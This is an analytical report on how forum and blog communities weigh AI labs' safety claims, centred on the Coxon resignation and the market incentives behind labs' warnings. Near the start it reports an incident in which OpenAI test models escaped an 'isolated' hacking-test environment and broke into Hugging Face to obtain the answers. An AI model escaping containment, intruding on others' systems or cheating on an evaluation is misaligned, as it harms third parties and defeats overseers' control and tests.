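# How online technical communities judge the credibility of AI safety claims

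## Who is judging, and what are they judging?

Companies that develop frontier AI models ("labs"), such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, regularly tell the public how dangerous a model is, how well its safeguards work and what they will do about the risks. Outsiders can check few of these safety claims when a lab makes them, but programmers, researchers and hobbyists still judge them on a handful of websites, often within hours.

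On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that during an internal test of their hacking ability, its models had got out of the test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers. The first commenter in *Unreleased OpenAI model escapes containment and hacks into Hugging Face*, a thread on the small discussion site Tildes, called this "fearmongering marketing". The top commenter on Hacker News asked why OpenAI should be building such systems at all if it could not contain them.

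### The venues

Hacker News is a site where users submit links, vote on them and discuss them. It belongs to the startup investor Y Combinator, and programmers and founders make up much of its audience. Around 2022, its moderator Daniel Gackle, who posts as dang, said it had about 5 million unique users a month, and about 1,300 submissions and 13,000 comments a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used to run Y Combinator, so readers sometimes wonder about favoritism. According to the site's FAQ, the staff are editorially independent and moderate less when a Y Combinator startup is the topic.

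Reddit is divided into forums called subreddits, each with its own volunteer moderators. Four matter most here. People on r/LocalLLaMA use their own machines to run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They therefore have a stake in any argument that models are too dangerous to release. r/MachineLearning draws researchers and engineers, r/singularity draws people who expect very fast progress and mostly look forward to it, and r/ClaudeAI is for users of Anthropic's Claude.

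LessWrong grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on rationality, and its members were arguing about catastrophic risk from AI years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The EA Forum is a similar site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and funds a fair amount of AI safety research. Lab employees post on both but are more visible on X, where they argue with critics directly. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* follows one such exchange, about slowing AI development, between an OpenAI researcher known as Roon and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute. Roon's large following has made the account a very unofficial voice of OpenAI.

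People who maintain open-source software also judge these claims on their blogs. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, reconstructed the sequence of events from OpenAI's statement, Hugging Face's earlier disclosure, and the paper describing the test. Few forum comments have room for that. Blog posts have no scores of their own, but forum users often share them and vote on them.

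### How a post rises or disappears

A Hacker News story begins on a page of new submissions. Stories have no down arrow, so voters can only raise it or ignore it. The site then divides the story's points by a power of its age. The FAQ leaves out the exponents, but *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) gave a version of the formula as it stood at the time:

$$\text{score} = \frac{(\text{votes} - 1)^{0.8}}{(\text{age in hours} + 2)^{1.8}} \times \text{penalties}$$

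Age has the larger exponent in this formula, so every story eventually falls in the ranking. A story with 101 votes after one hour would need about 2,260 votes by the tenth hour to keep the same score.

Penalties are the hardest part of the ranking for readers to understand. Users can flag a story they think does not belong, which lowers its rank. Flags, software or a moderator can also kill a post, which hides it from everyone who has not changed a setting to see dead posts. Other software demotes "overheated" discussions. In 2013, it severely penalized controversial stories once they reached 40 comments. The site also weights some accounts and domains, and moderators intervene by hand. An accusation that a lab is lying is likely to attract many angry comments quickly, so it may fall off the front page because people are arguing about it. A reader who sees it vanish cannot tell whether the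 cause was the argument, a moderator's decision or a campaign of flagging.

Buried posts can return to view. Users with at least 30 karma (roughly, upvotes received minus downvotes) can vouch for a dead post, and Y Combinator's *Two HN Announcements* explains that enough vouches restore it. Moderators and a few reviewers also search old submissions for good ones that nobody noticed, and software places these at random on the lower part of the front page. dang's *Show HN* post calls this system the second-chance pool.

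Comments also rank by points and age, but users who have earned about 500 karma can downvote them, which fades the text. Threads close to new comments after two weeks. For safety claims, this limit may matter more than the ranking formula, because the evidence that would settle a claim often takes months to arrive, and by then nobody can add it to the discussion where people formed their opinions.

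Reddit lets newcomers vote posts and comments down as well as up. In the ranking code it once published, a post needs ten times the net votes to rank level with one posted 12.5 hours later, so its first ten votes raise its rank as much as the next ninety. By default, Reddit ranks comments by the share of their votes that are positive, with a correction for small numbers of votes. Each subreddit's moderators can remove any post or comment they like.

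On LessWrong, whose software the EA Forum also uses, a vote from someone with high karma counts for more than a vote from a new member. Comments there have separate scores for quality and agreement, so a reader can upvote a good argument even if they disagree with its conclusion. Hacker News and Reddit combine both judgments in a single score.

X has no common front page. Its main feed ranks posts separately for each user, largely by predicting what that user will reply to, like or repost, so two people can get opposite impressions of how an announcement was received. On most of these sites, people can usually see the score or like count before they vote, and herding experiments have measured how much that sways them. Hacker News is a partial exception because it shows everyone a story's points but shows a comment's points only to the person who wrote it. Readers can still get a hint from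 the order of the comments and the faded text of unpopular ones.

### Who comments

Most readers never write anything. Hacker News gets 13,000 comments a day, or about 390,000 a month, so even if nobody commented twice, fewer than 8 percent of its 5 million monthly users would have commented. The true share is much smaller because regulars comment many times.

Even among Reddit users active in a given month, 20 percent write 84 percent of the comments and about half write only one, according to *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025). *Multi-layer network analysis of deliberation in an online discussion platform* (2024) compared 72 subreddits over eight weeks and found a similar number of highly active users in each, regardless of how many subscribers it had. Two very different forums, r/MadeMeSmile and r/neoliberal, each had around 2,000 people who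 wrote 16 or more comments. If that holds for the AI subreddits, doubling a forum's readership does not double the number of people who set its tone.

These people choose to comment, and the audience's votes may then affect who keeps commenting. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling Participation in Online Political Discussions with a Collective Field Experiment*, recruited 520 Americans into six private Reddit communities to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. Participants whose comments drew more upvotes than downvotes went on to comment more. This is a correlation from political discussions, but it suggests how a forum's regulars could come to resemble the people who vote on its comments. People who write "Hacker News thinks" are usually describing what a few hundred people wrote and a larger, unknown number approved.

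The venues also differ in how their members argue. Díaz Ferreyra, Gurupathi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants*, collected 14,253 comments about GitHub Copilot, a tool that writes code, from Reddit, Hacker News and the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. They searched these for security terms and checked the matches by hand, which left 383 comments that voiced a real concern about security, privacy or trust: 193 from Reddit, 170 from Hacker News and 20 from Stack Overflow. Hacker News commenters often cited research papers or news reports, and discussed why Copilot wrote insecure code and how to limit the damage. Redditors mixed technical criticism with personal experience and ethics. Stack Overflow users mostly corrected the code being discussed, in a neutral tone. The mood on the other two sites was negative, most of all about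 trust in Copilot and overreliance on it.

The comparison is descriptive, with no tests of statistical significance. The researchers reviewed every Hacker News and Stack Overflow candidate from a list of 266 search terms, but narrowed the much larger Reddit set with just six, one of which was "trust". That filter may partly explain why Reddit supplied 67 percent of the comments about eroding trust. The subreddits were also general programming and AI forums, none of them among the four described above. The finding about styles of argument seems more reliable than the percentages. It means that people are likely to respond to the same safety claim by asking for sources in one community and by describing a bad experience with the product in another.

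### Four kinds of claim

Commenters tend to believe or disbelieve a lab's announcement as a whole. OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face contained at least four kinds of claim, and each would need different evidence.

Some of the claims were about capability, meaning what the models can do, which a test can check. The test in this case, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks built from real software vulnerabilities. It is public, so outsiders can run it on any model they have access to, but not on the unreleased model that took part in the break-in, which OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted. People discussing Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, faced the same obstacle. The break-in itself had a second source, Hugging Face, which reported the intrusion on July 16, before it knew whose models were responsible.

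OpenAI also made claims about safeguards, describing the test environment as "highly isolated" in the same statement that reported how the models had left it. Outsiders can refute such a claim with a single public failure. Several commenters on Tildes did so from the description alone, pointing out that an environment with any path to the internet is not isolated. Confirming that a safeguard works is much harder because someone with access to the system has to test it. OpenAI said that METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI systems, would assess the models' behavior and publish their findings and the scope of their work.

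To check a lab's commitment, a community needs only a dated record and someone who remembers to look. OpenAI's promise of a technical report "in the coming weeks" can be checked, but the timing is loose. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Outsiders cannot inspect the weaknesses, because the labs are working out with the US government what to disclose and when. But both labs also made a firmer commitment to move their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, so by July of that year anyone can ask whether they did.

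Conditional promises are harder to judge, because a dated record is of little help while the lab itself decides whether the condition has been met. OpenAI's safety framework commits the company to halt further development of a model that reaches a "critical" level of hacking ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In *A big week for AI denialism*, Platformer argued that the Hugging Face models seemed to meet that definition. It asked OpenAI whether they did and got no answer.

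The last kind of claim concerns motive or belief. OpenAI wrote that it takes its responsibility to prepare for risks seriously. No test can verify that, so it can only be inferred from indirect evidence, such as what the company gave up, what its staff do when nobody is asking, and whether its conduct matches what it professes. Motive is also the only subject on which commenters can form an opinion without access or technical knowledge, which may be part of why threads spend so much time on it. Willison found the word "marketing" 81 times in the Hacker News discussion of the incident. The count includes people rejecting the accusation as well as people making it, but both groups were arguing about motive.

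### Sincere, competent, correct

People arguing about a safety claim usually conflate three questions, which are whether the speakers believe what they say, whether they are competent, and whether the claim is true. Any combination of answers is possible. For example, a publicity department can exploit a break-in that really happened, and a frightened researcher can sincerely report a danger that does not exist.

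The security researcher Marcus Hutchins kept his judgments of OpenAI's factual claims, sincerity and competence fairly separate. He accepted that the break-in took place, but in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* he called OpenAI's statement a PR announcement first and an admission of fault second. He was harsher about the company's competence, saying the real story was its recklessness in running models with reduced guardrails in badly sealed environments.

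On the Tildes thread, a commenter called F13 combined the questions of whether OpenAI was responsible and whether it was sincere. F13 argued that any responsible organization that believed half of what AI companies claim about their models would have cut the test environment off from the internet completely. Since OpenAI had not, it was irresponsible, did not believe the claims, or both. Another user, kovboydan, replied that a company could believe every word and still be irresponsible. The reply seems right, and it greatly weakens the argument as evidence of insincerity. Poor containment suggests that a lab is insincere only if people who believe in a danger are rarely careless with it, and the history of industrial accidents gives little reason to think that is true.

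Readers can confuse a lab's motives with the truth of its claims. Someone who has decided that an announcement is marketing may see no need to ask whether it is true, even though nobody has checked. Someone who believes the lab's staff are sincere may take their word for a measurement.

### Skepticism and cynicism

In this report, skepticism means withholding belief until there is evidence and changing one's mind when it comes. Cynicism means assuming, before examining the evidence, that people act from self-interest. A skeptic and a cynic can post the same comment on the day of an announcement, and the difference between them shows later, when they respond to new evidence.

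Astral Codex Ten gives a good example of skepticism in the first sense. After Altman said that OpenAI had paused training because of the incident, the blogger counted this against the theory that the incident was hype, reasoning that a company would not invent an incident that forced it to pause. The blogger added that this judgment would reverse if it turned out that OpenAI had needed to stop anyway to rearrange its hardware and had passed the pause off as caution. Skepticism in this sense requires saying in advance what would count against your view, which this writer did despite worrying about AI risk and being inclined to believe the story.

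Platformer quoted a Bluesky user who dismissed new reports about OpenAI's models as a marketing pitch by a private company that depends on investment. The columnist, who discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models, that they had hacked a partner and that the company had not noticed for days. OpenAI does depend on investors, but this was equally true before the incident and is consistent with both a true announcement and a false one, so it doesn't help anyone judge the reports. Hugging Face's earlier disclosure should have counted heavily against the idea that OpenAI made the story up. A determined cynic can still decide that Hugging Face was in on it, which is the reasoning Willison objected to.

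Skepticism is harder to distinguish from cynicism when distrust rests on a lab's record. In the branch of the Hacker News thread that foo12bar started, a commenter called ethin wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic "cry wolf way too much" for people to take their warnings seriously. If the earlier warnings were exaggerated, that is evidence, and a skeptic should discount the next one. This becomes cynicism when false alarms lower a lab's credibility but alarms that prove true do nothing to restore it.

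## How do commenters decide whether a lab means what it says?

Commenters cannot observe what a lab's staff believe, so they infer it from what the staff do, what they stand to gain and who agrees with them. They usually have little evidence beyond an announcement. In September 2026, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic gave them much more, and they argued for days about how to weigh it.

### The Coxon resignation

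On September 8, Jacob Coxon wrote in seven posts on X that he had resigned because OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. Coxon, 27, had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text.

In the third post, Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". If anything, he said, executives and senior researchers toned down their fears for the press. By his account, many people at OpenAI kept working because they had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but thought nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to build it first.

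Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied within hours that Coxon was correct. He personally estimated a greater than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account. Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried.

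In *I Agree With Jacob*, the technology blogger paddo (2026) put Coxon's first post at 169 million views by September 13. Lichtenberg noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) that Jan Leike's very similar resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg also cited research on availability cascades, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people hear it repeatedly. Cascades amplify true warnings as readily as false ones, so Coxon's reach is not evidence that he was more credible than the people who had said the same thing earlier.

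The main Hacker News thread had 564 points and 766 comments after nine hours. The Hacker News comments discussed below come from a second thread, about a news report of Hubinger's reply.

Critics soon attacked Coxon's motives. Eighteen minutes before his first post, the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive quoting him, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes, so he had evidently arranged some publicity. Others alleged a funding trail leading to fellowships for safety advocates, which paddo considered a weaker charge, though nobody had answered it. Critics also complained that describing his time at both companies as "three years" hid how briefly he had worked at Anthropic. In a reply reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer expressed surprise that Coxon could be so definite "after six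 weeks on the job".

These charges could all be accurate and still be weak evidence about sincerity. A person who really thinks the world is in danger wants newspaper coverage at least as much as an attention-seeker does. Bremmer's remark is about competence, specifically how much Coxon could have learned in his time at Anthropic. Coxon has said he was there for four months, which would mean he started in May, but paddo cites a report that he joined in July. Either way, he saw fairly little of the company, and paddo sensibly gives more weight to the colleagues who confirmed what Coxon wrote.

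### What the resignation cost

Better evidence came the next day, when Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (*Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He forfeited the shares and therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. Axios contrasted him with other researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably kept their stock.

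Commenters often discount warnings from people who are already rich, reasoning that they risk little by speaking out. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril, one forum user posted a mock translation of his message that ended "I'm out, I got paid $74 million last year." The user gave no source for the figure, which was probably a joke.

These commenters wanted what economists call a costly signal. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered employers who can see an applicant's degree but not their ability. If studying is harder for less able people, only abler applicants will find a degree worth the effort, so employers can learn something from it even if the course taught nothing useful. If studying were equally hard for everyone, employers would learn nothing from a degree. So the size of a lab's sacrifice matters less than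 whether it would be harder for an insincere lab to make.

Henrich (2009) proposed in *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation and religion* that, because talk is an easy way to manipulate people, learners evolved to look for actions that would disadvantage a speaker who did not hold the professed belief.

Coxon's timing is fairly convincing by this standard. Someone who thought the danger was urgent had a reason to post immediately, while someone who wanted attention but did not believe the warning could have waited two months, collected the shares and posted the same thread. The shares may also have been worth less to a believer, since money is of little use after a catastrophe, although a believer might equally expect AI companies to become extremely valuable first.

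The sacrifice is limited evidence of Coxon's sincerity, because Axios did not report what the shares were worth and he still holds equity in OpenAI. That equity could gain value if warnings make AI look powerful, as people who call them marketing believe, or lose value if warnings lead to the temporary ban on improving models that he suggested might be necessary. Readers have to decide how warnings affect share prices before they can count the equity for or against him.

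Fame is also a reward. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* mocked the interviews that followed and how quickly an obscure researcher had become a prominent critic, though it accepted that he would not profit from a higher valuation of Anthropic.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried that pressure to race would lead to cut corners in the future. This admission is good evidence of his honesty, because people who invent a scandal seldom volunteer that they saw no wrongdoing. It also weakens his charge that Anthropic is already behaving irresponsibly.

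Anthropic has a similar problem when it hires. According to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026), interviewers have asked candidates how they would feel if the company's stock went to zero. One applicant wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for discussing workplaces, that they had honestly said they would be unhappy, and that the interviewer did not seem to like the answer. A candidate who cares only about money can easily give the approved answer, and anyone who reads Blind knows the question may come up. The answer is therefore almost no evidence of sincerity compared with Coxon's lost shares.

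### How far should a signal move a reader?

Bayes' rule makes this reasoning more exact. It is easiest to use with odds, where even odds mean a 50 percent chance that the speaker is sincere. For any piece of evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(\text{sincere}\mid E)}{P(\text{insincere}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{sincere})}{P(\text{insincere})} \times \frac{P(E\mid \text{sincere})}{P(E\mid \text{insincere})}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the evidence would be if the speaker were sincere with how probable it would be if the speaker were not. A ratio of 1 means the evidence should not change anyone's mind, however dramatic it looks.

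The following numbers are invented to show how this works. A reader starts at even odds about a lab researcher. The reader thinks there is a 0.8 chance that a sincere researcher would issue a public warning, and a 0.6 chance that an insincere one would, perhaps because warnings are good for a career. The ratio is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, so hearing the warning moves the reader from 50 percent to 57 percent. Then the researcher resigns before their equity vests. The reader gives this a probability of 0.05 for a sincere researcher and 0.005 for an insincere one, a ratio of 10:

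$$1 \times \frac{0.8}{0.6} \times \frac{0.05}{0.005} \approx 13.3, \qquad \frac{13.3}{1 + 13.3} \approx 0.93$$

The reader is now 93 percent confident that the researcher is sincere, and nearly all of the increase comes from the resignation. The reader thinks only 1 in 20 sincere researchers would resign, but the resignation is still strong evidence because insincere researchers would be even less likely to do it.

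Multiplying the two ratios assumes the signals are independent within each group, meaning that people who warn are no more likely to resign than people who don't. That is doubtful, because people who resign in protest usually say why. But the assumption makes little difference here, because if everyone who resigned also issued a warning, the warning would add no evidence beyond the resignation and the answer would be 91 percent.

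The guess about insincere people matters far more. If 2 percent of them would give up their shares in exchange for fame, instead of 0.5 percent, the probability that Coxon is sincere drops from 93 percent to 77 percent. A good argument about Coxon's sincerity would therefore be mostly about how often people who don't believe in the danger walk away from unvested shares to warn about it, which nobody seems to have counted.

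With the original numbers, a suspicious reader who started out 10 percent confident that the researcher was sincere would end at about 60 percent. To stay at 10 percent, the reader would have to think an insincere researcher was just as likely as a sincere one to act this way. Some readers may think so, but they should be able to explain why an insincere researcher would not have waited for the shares.

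All of these percentages concern sincerity, not the probability that AI will kill everyone. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called Coxon's extinction claim preposterous, but attributed it to too much time immersed in the industry and did not treat it as a lie. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, also took Anthropic's staff at their word, guessing that a quasi-religious belief in salvation through technology drives the labs. He found this more alarming than a sales pitch. Both writers could accept the 93 percent figure without changing their minds about extinction.

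A lab researcher's sincerity is some evidence that a claim is true, because lab researchers see unreleased models and might know something that outsiders do not. The strength of that evidence depends on what they have seen. As paddo pointed out, Hubinger's 10 percent figure is a belief and not a measurement.

### Other tests of the speaker

Sperber and colleagues (2010) argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. Communication is worthwhile only if listeners can avoid being misled too often. People use some of these mechanisms to judge whether a speaker is competent and well-intentioned, and others to judge the content, mainly by checking whether it fits what they already believe. On this account, people can be vigilant and still trust others, as long as they don't trust blindly.

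Some commenters in the threads judge the content of a claim, and others judge its source. One Hacker News commenter ignored who Coxon and Hubinger were and argued that a language model can only generate text, so the danger lies in the ordinary software that humans connect it to. Another replied that a lead researcher at Anthropic was unlikely to be confused about this. Claims about superintelligence are hard to judge by content because few readers have relevant experience to compare them with, and those who already have a view will mostly find it confirmed. This may be why so many people judge the speaker instead.

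Some commenters look for hypocrisy. One scoffed at the idea that an ethical lab that sincerely saw a 10 percent chance of human extinction would partner with Palantir, a data company that works with the US military. Comparing conduct with words is a good test if the speaker controls the conduct and nearly anyone who held the belief would have acted differently. Neither condition holds well here. Hubinger made the estimate, but the contracts are Anthropic's, and a person could dread an uncontrollable superintelligence while approving of military customers.

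The comparison works better for company promises. MPR News noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) that Anthropic had recently said it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". If the company means it, it should eventually delay or withhold a model to its own disadvantage. Readers can also say beforehand what conduct would persuade them. One LessWrong commenter listed "possibly costly" steps that would be partly reassuring about Anthropic's governance, such as having a member of the alignment team report directly to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's board. A list like this makes it harder for the lab to present something it was already doing as proof of good faith, and for the commenter to keep demanding more.

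Another commenter said that by now "the boy who cried wolf is an ai researcher". Past accuracy is a useful guide when the same speaker has made predictions whose dates have passed. Coxon had no such record for the thread to examine, so the commenter was judging him by the record of his whole profession. Newport did something similar by recalling a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months from runaway self-improvement. Even a speaker's own record is better evidence of judgment than of honesty, because a researcher whose forecasts keep failing may, unlike the boy in the fable, have believed every one of them.

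A person's stated concern about AI is harder to dismiss if it predates their financial incentive to express it. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, observed that the latest warnings came as AI companies were about to go public and their products were taking off, but acknowledged that the concern was longstanding and had motivated many of the labs' founders. Financial incentives cannot easily explain statements made before those incentives existed, so this test works for people with old, dated statements to check, such as those who posted on LessWrong in its early years. It is less useful for recent hires who first expressed concern publicly after a lab began paying them.

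An old belief also doesn't explain why someone voices it at a particular moment. A company could sincerely hold the same view for 10 years and talk about it most in the month before its shares go on sale. That timing would be a reason to distrust the claim of new urgency, which was Benthall's complaint, without doubting the belief itself. One commenter on Newport's post went further and advised looking at incentives before anything else. Looking at incentives had persuaded this commenter to bet on human extinction, so the advice wasn't purely cynical.

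Many readers also look for agreement from people with nothing to gain. Newport appealed to this standard by speaking for computer scientists without formal ties to Silicon Valley. He wrote that many of them doubt that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. On the other side, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) listed nine experts who had warned that AI could kill everyone, and reported that Coxon's thread had prompted others at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to speak up. The lab employees among them have a stake in the question, and they are not very independent of one another, since they share workplaces and were reacting to the same post.

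The best witness depends on what is in dispute. In his third post, Coxon made a claim about what lab staff believe, and lab staff are best placed to confirm it. Newport cannot know what Anthropic's researchers say to each other in private, but can more credibly claim to be impartial about whether they are right. The ideal witness to a lab's sincerity has worked there and no longer has a stake in it. In Anthropic's case, Coxon comes closer to this than the colleagues who backed him.

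### If they believe it, why do they stay?

The recurring argument in the second Hacker News thread was about Hubinger. One commenter found it bizarre to say what he said about technology you are helping to build, and thought the public would want to punish anyone who said it about a biology lab or a nuclear reactor. "But by not quitting it's clear that he himself doesn't really believe it," the commenter concluded. The commenter then distinguished two meanings of "believe", one political and one that a person acts on. On this view, Hubinger believes it only in the political sense.

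The best reply came from a commenter who put numbers on the decision. In the example, Hubinger thinks the chance of destruction is 10 percent if he stays and 13 percent if he quits, so he should stay if he opposes destruction. Quitting looks like the obvious response to a dangerous employer only if it reduces the danger, and someone who believes other companies would carry on regardless has reason to doubt that it would.

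Three percentage points is far too large an effect for one person. With about 8 billion people alive, it would mean that a single resignation causes 240 million deaths on average. But the argument works with a much smaller effect. If quitting raised the risk by only a millionth of a percentage point, it would still cause about 80 expected deaths, which would outweigh most people's reasons for changing jobs. The argument does require that quitting raises the risk. That is plausible for someone like Hubinger, who works on making AI systems safe, but much less plausible for a pretraining researcher like Coxon, whose work makes models more capable. Hubinger could therefore honestly use this reasoning to stay at Anthropic, and Coxon could use it to leave.

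Other commenters questioned whether staying would help at all. One had compared the situation to the Manhattan Project, with Hubinger working to counter the threat of another lab getting there first. Someone asked how that would work, since nuclear deterrence relies on a physical threat, but one lab building a superintelligence would not stop another from building its own. This is a serious objection to Anthropic's strategy, and Coxon made a related one when he called the race a "hubristic gamble". It does not show that Hubinger is insincere, since he could sincerely believe in the strategy even if it is a bad one.

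Another commenter suggested a financial motive, writing "Or he is paid >1M USD per year" without giving a source for the figure. High pay would give Hubinger a reason to stay whether or not he believed the warning. The defense that staying is rational therefore shows only that his conduct is consistent with sincerity, since greed would explain it just as well.

Under the invented numbers from the earlier calculation, staying at a lab is weak evidence either way. If 5 percent of sincere researchers and 0.5 percent of insincere ones would quit, then 95 percent and 99.5 percent would stay. The likelihood ratio for staying is 0.95/0.995, or about 0.95, which lowers a reader's confidence that a researcher is sincere from 50 percent to 49. For staying to lower it to 10 percent, about nine in ten sincere researchers would have to quit. The commenter who was sure that Hubinger did not believe his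 own warning was assuming a similarly high rate.

There is little reason to think that nearly everyone who believes AI is dangerous would quit a lab. Lichtenberg mentions a July 2026 open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. If believers nearly always quit, most of the signers were pretending. A simpler explanation is that people often stay in jobs that worry them, though a cynic could still believe the signers were pretending. One commenter suggested that some anxious people try to control a dangerous situation while others flee it, and that Hubinger and Coxon were one example of each.

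Pay can also affect a belief without making it insincere. A researcher with a large salary has a strong motive to believe that their own work reduces the risk, and may honestly come to believe it. Another Hacker News commenter suspected that every big AI company thinks AI will harm humanity in the long term, "but not their ai". People who believed this would be sincere, but outsiders would still have good reason to doubt their judgment about whether to continue the work.

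Hubinger's statement may be better evidence than his decision to stay. While his employer was preparing to sell shares, he said publicly that it had no plan for its central safety problem. Someone paid to be optimistic would probably not have volunteered this. But saying it may have carried little risk for him at Anthropic, where colleagues were making similar statements and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said days later that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

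To tell whether lab employees believe what they say or say it because they are paid to, commenters would need to find behavior that only one of these explanations predicts. An Anthropic employee who holds equity has described one possibility on LessWrong. The employee had pledged half of the equity to charity and had thought fairly seriously about irrevocably giving away all of it or never taking possession of it, mainly so that outsiders could see that at least one staff member was free of that bias. The employee did not expect this to make much practical difference. It would still be good evidence of sincerity, because a person who stays for the money has little reason to give it away.

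## Are warnings of danger a sales pitch?

When a company says its own product is dangerous, people ask what it gains by saying so. The usual answer on technical forums is "marketing", which can mean at least three different things. Some think the warning advertises how powerful the product is. Others think talk of a distant catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI is doing now. Supporters of open models often fear that frightened governments will write rules only the largest companies can meet. A lab could be guilty of any one of these without the others, so each charge needs its own evidence.

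### Danger as advertising

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, presents a strong version of the charge that warnings of danger are advertising. The labs are spending enormous sums on an unproven business model, and both OpenAI and Anthropic hope to sell shares to the public. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that investors will only pay the prices the labs want for an extraordinarily powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than one that could end the species. If AI can do that, Serazio writes, "it can surely handle some work emails". Researchers and executives gave much the same warning in an open letter in March 2023, and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed.

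The investment shows that the warnings did not scare investors away, but it does not show that they attracted any. Serazio also concedes that the risks may be real, and that warnings are part of the sales pitch whether or not anyone intends them to be. This makes the argument hard to refute, but also of little use for judging whether the people who give the warnings are sincere.

Serazio's own research doesn't fit the charge very well. The themes of more than 70 television commercials for AI included efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, and the commercials Serazio describes offer help with book clubs, fan letters and eulogies. When companies pay for advertising, they seem to prefer promoting convenience to warning of danger. Someone who believes the charge could reply that commercials are for consumers, while the warnings are for investors and the press.

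Critics also call such warnings criti-hype. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, traces the word to Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology, who was complaining mainly about critics who accept a company's inflated claims and turn the promises into threats. Belshaw's example comes from the writer Cory Doctorow, who uses the phrase "mind-control ray" to mock the idea that Meta has technology amazingly good at making people buy things. A critic who condemns Meta for controlling minds helps it impress investors. Vinsel returned to the problem in 2024, complaining, according to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, that researchers who criticize the harms of technology often study the latest hyped invention, which few people use yet, instead of whatever is hurting people today.

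The word has since acquired a second meaning. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, uses it for companies that exaggerate the dangers of their own products to promote them. The critics Vinsel described could be entirely honest, whereas Jones accuses the labs of self-promotion. Using the word in either sense presupposes that the claims are inflated, which is usually the point in dispute. Before calling a warning criti-hype, a commenter has to show, with evidence about the technology, that the danger is exaggerated. Jones does call the risk of rogue AI building bioweapons or attacking infrastructure serious, and is right to make the narrower complaint that researchers keep offering round-number probabilities of extinction without evidence.

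### What OpenAI said about GPT-2

Developers were already accusing OpenAI of hype in 2019. On February 14 of that year, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The company published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, citing "concerns about malicious applications".

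OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release," though people often remember OpenAI saying it. *OpenAI*, an appeal in The Gradient to publish the model, linked the phrase to media coverage. The dangers OpenAI listed were misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, and spam. It did not mention extinction or loss of control. OpenAI called its release decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It also said that getting a good sample took a few tries and that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

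OpenAI did promote itself in the same announcement, so readers who suspected that the warning was also an advertisement could find support for that view. It described the samples as being of "unprecedented quality" and ended by inviting people excited about cutting-edge language models to apply for jobs.

GPT-2's abilities were real. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern who had worked on dialogue systems recalled searching one system's output in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence, and was shocked by GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns. The digital rights group EFF objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without backing them up. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for releasing the model, but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have done so.

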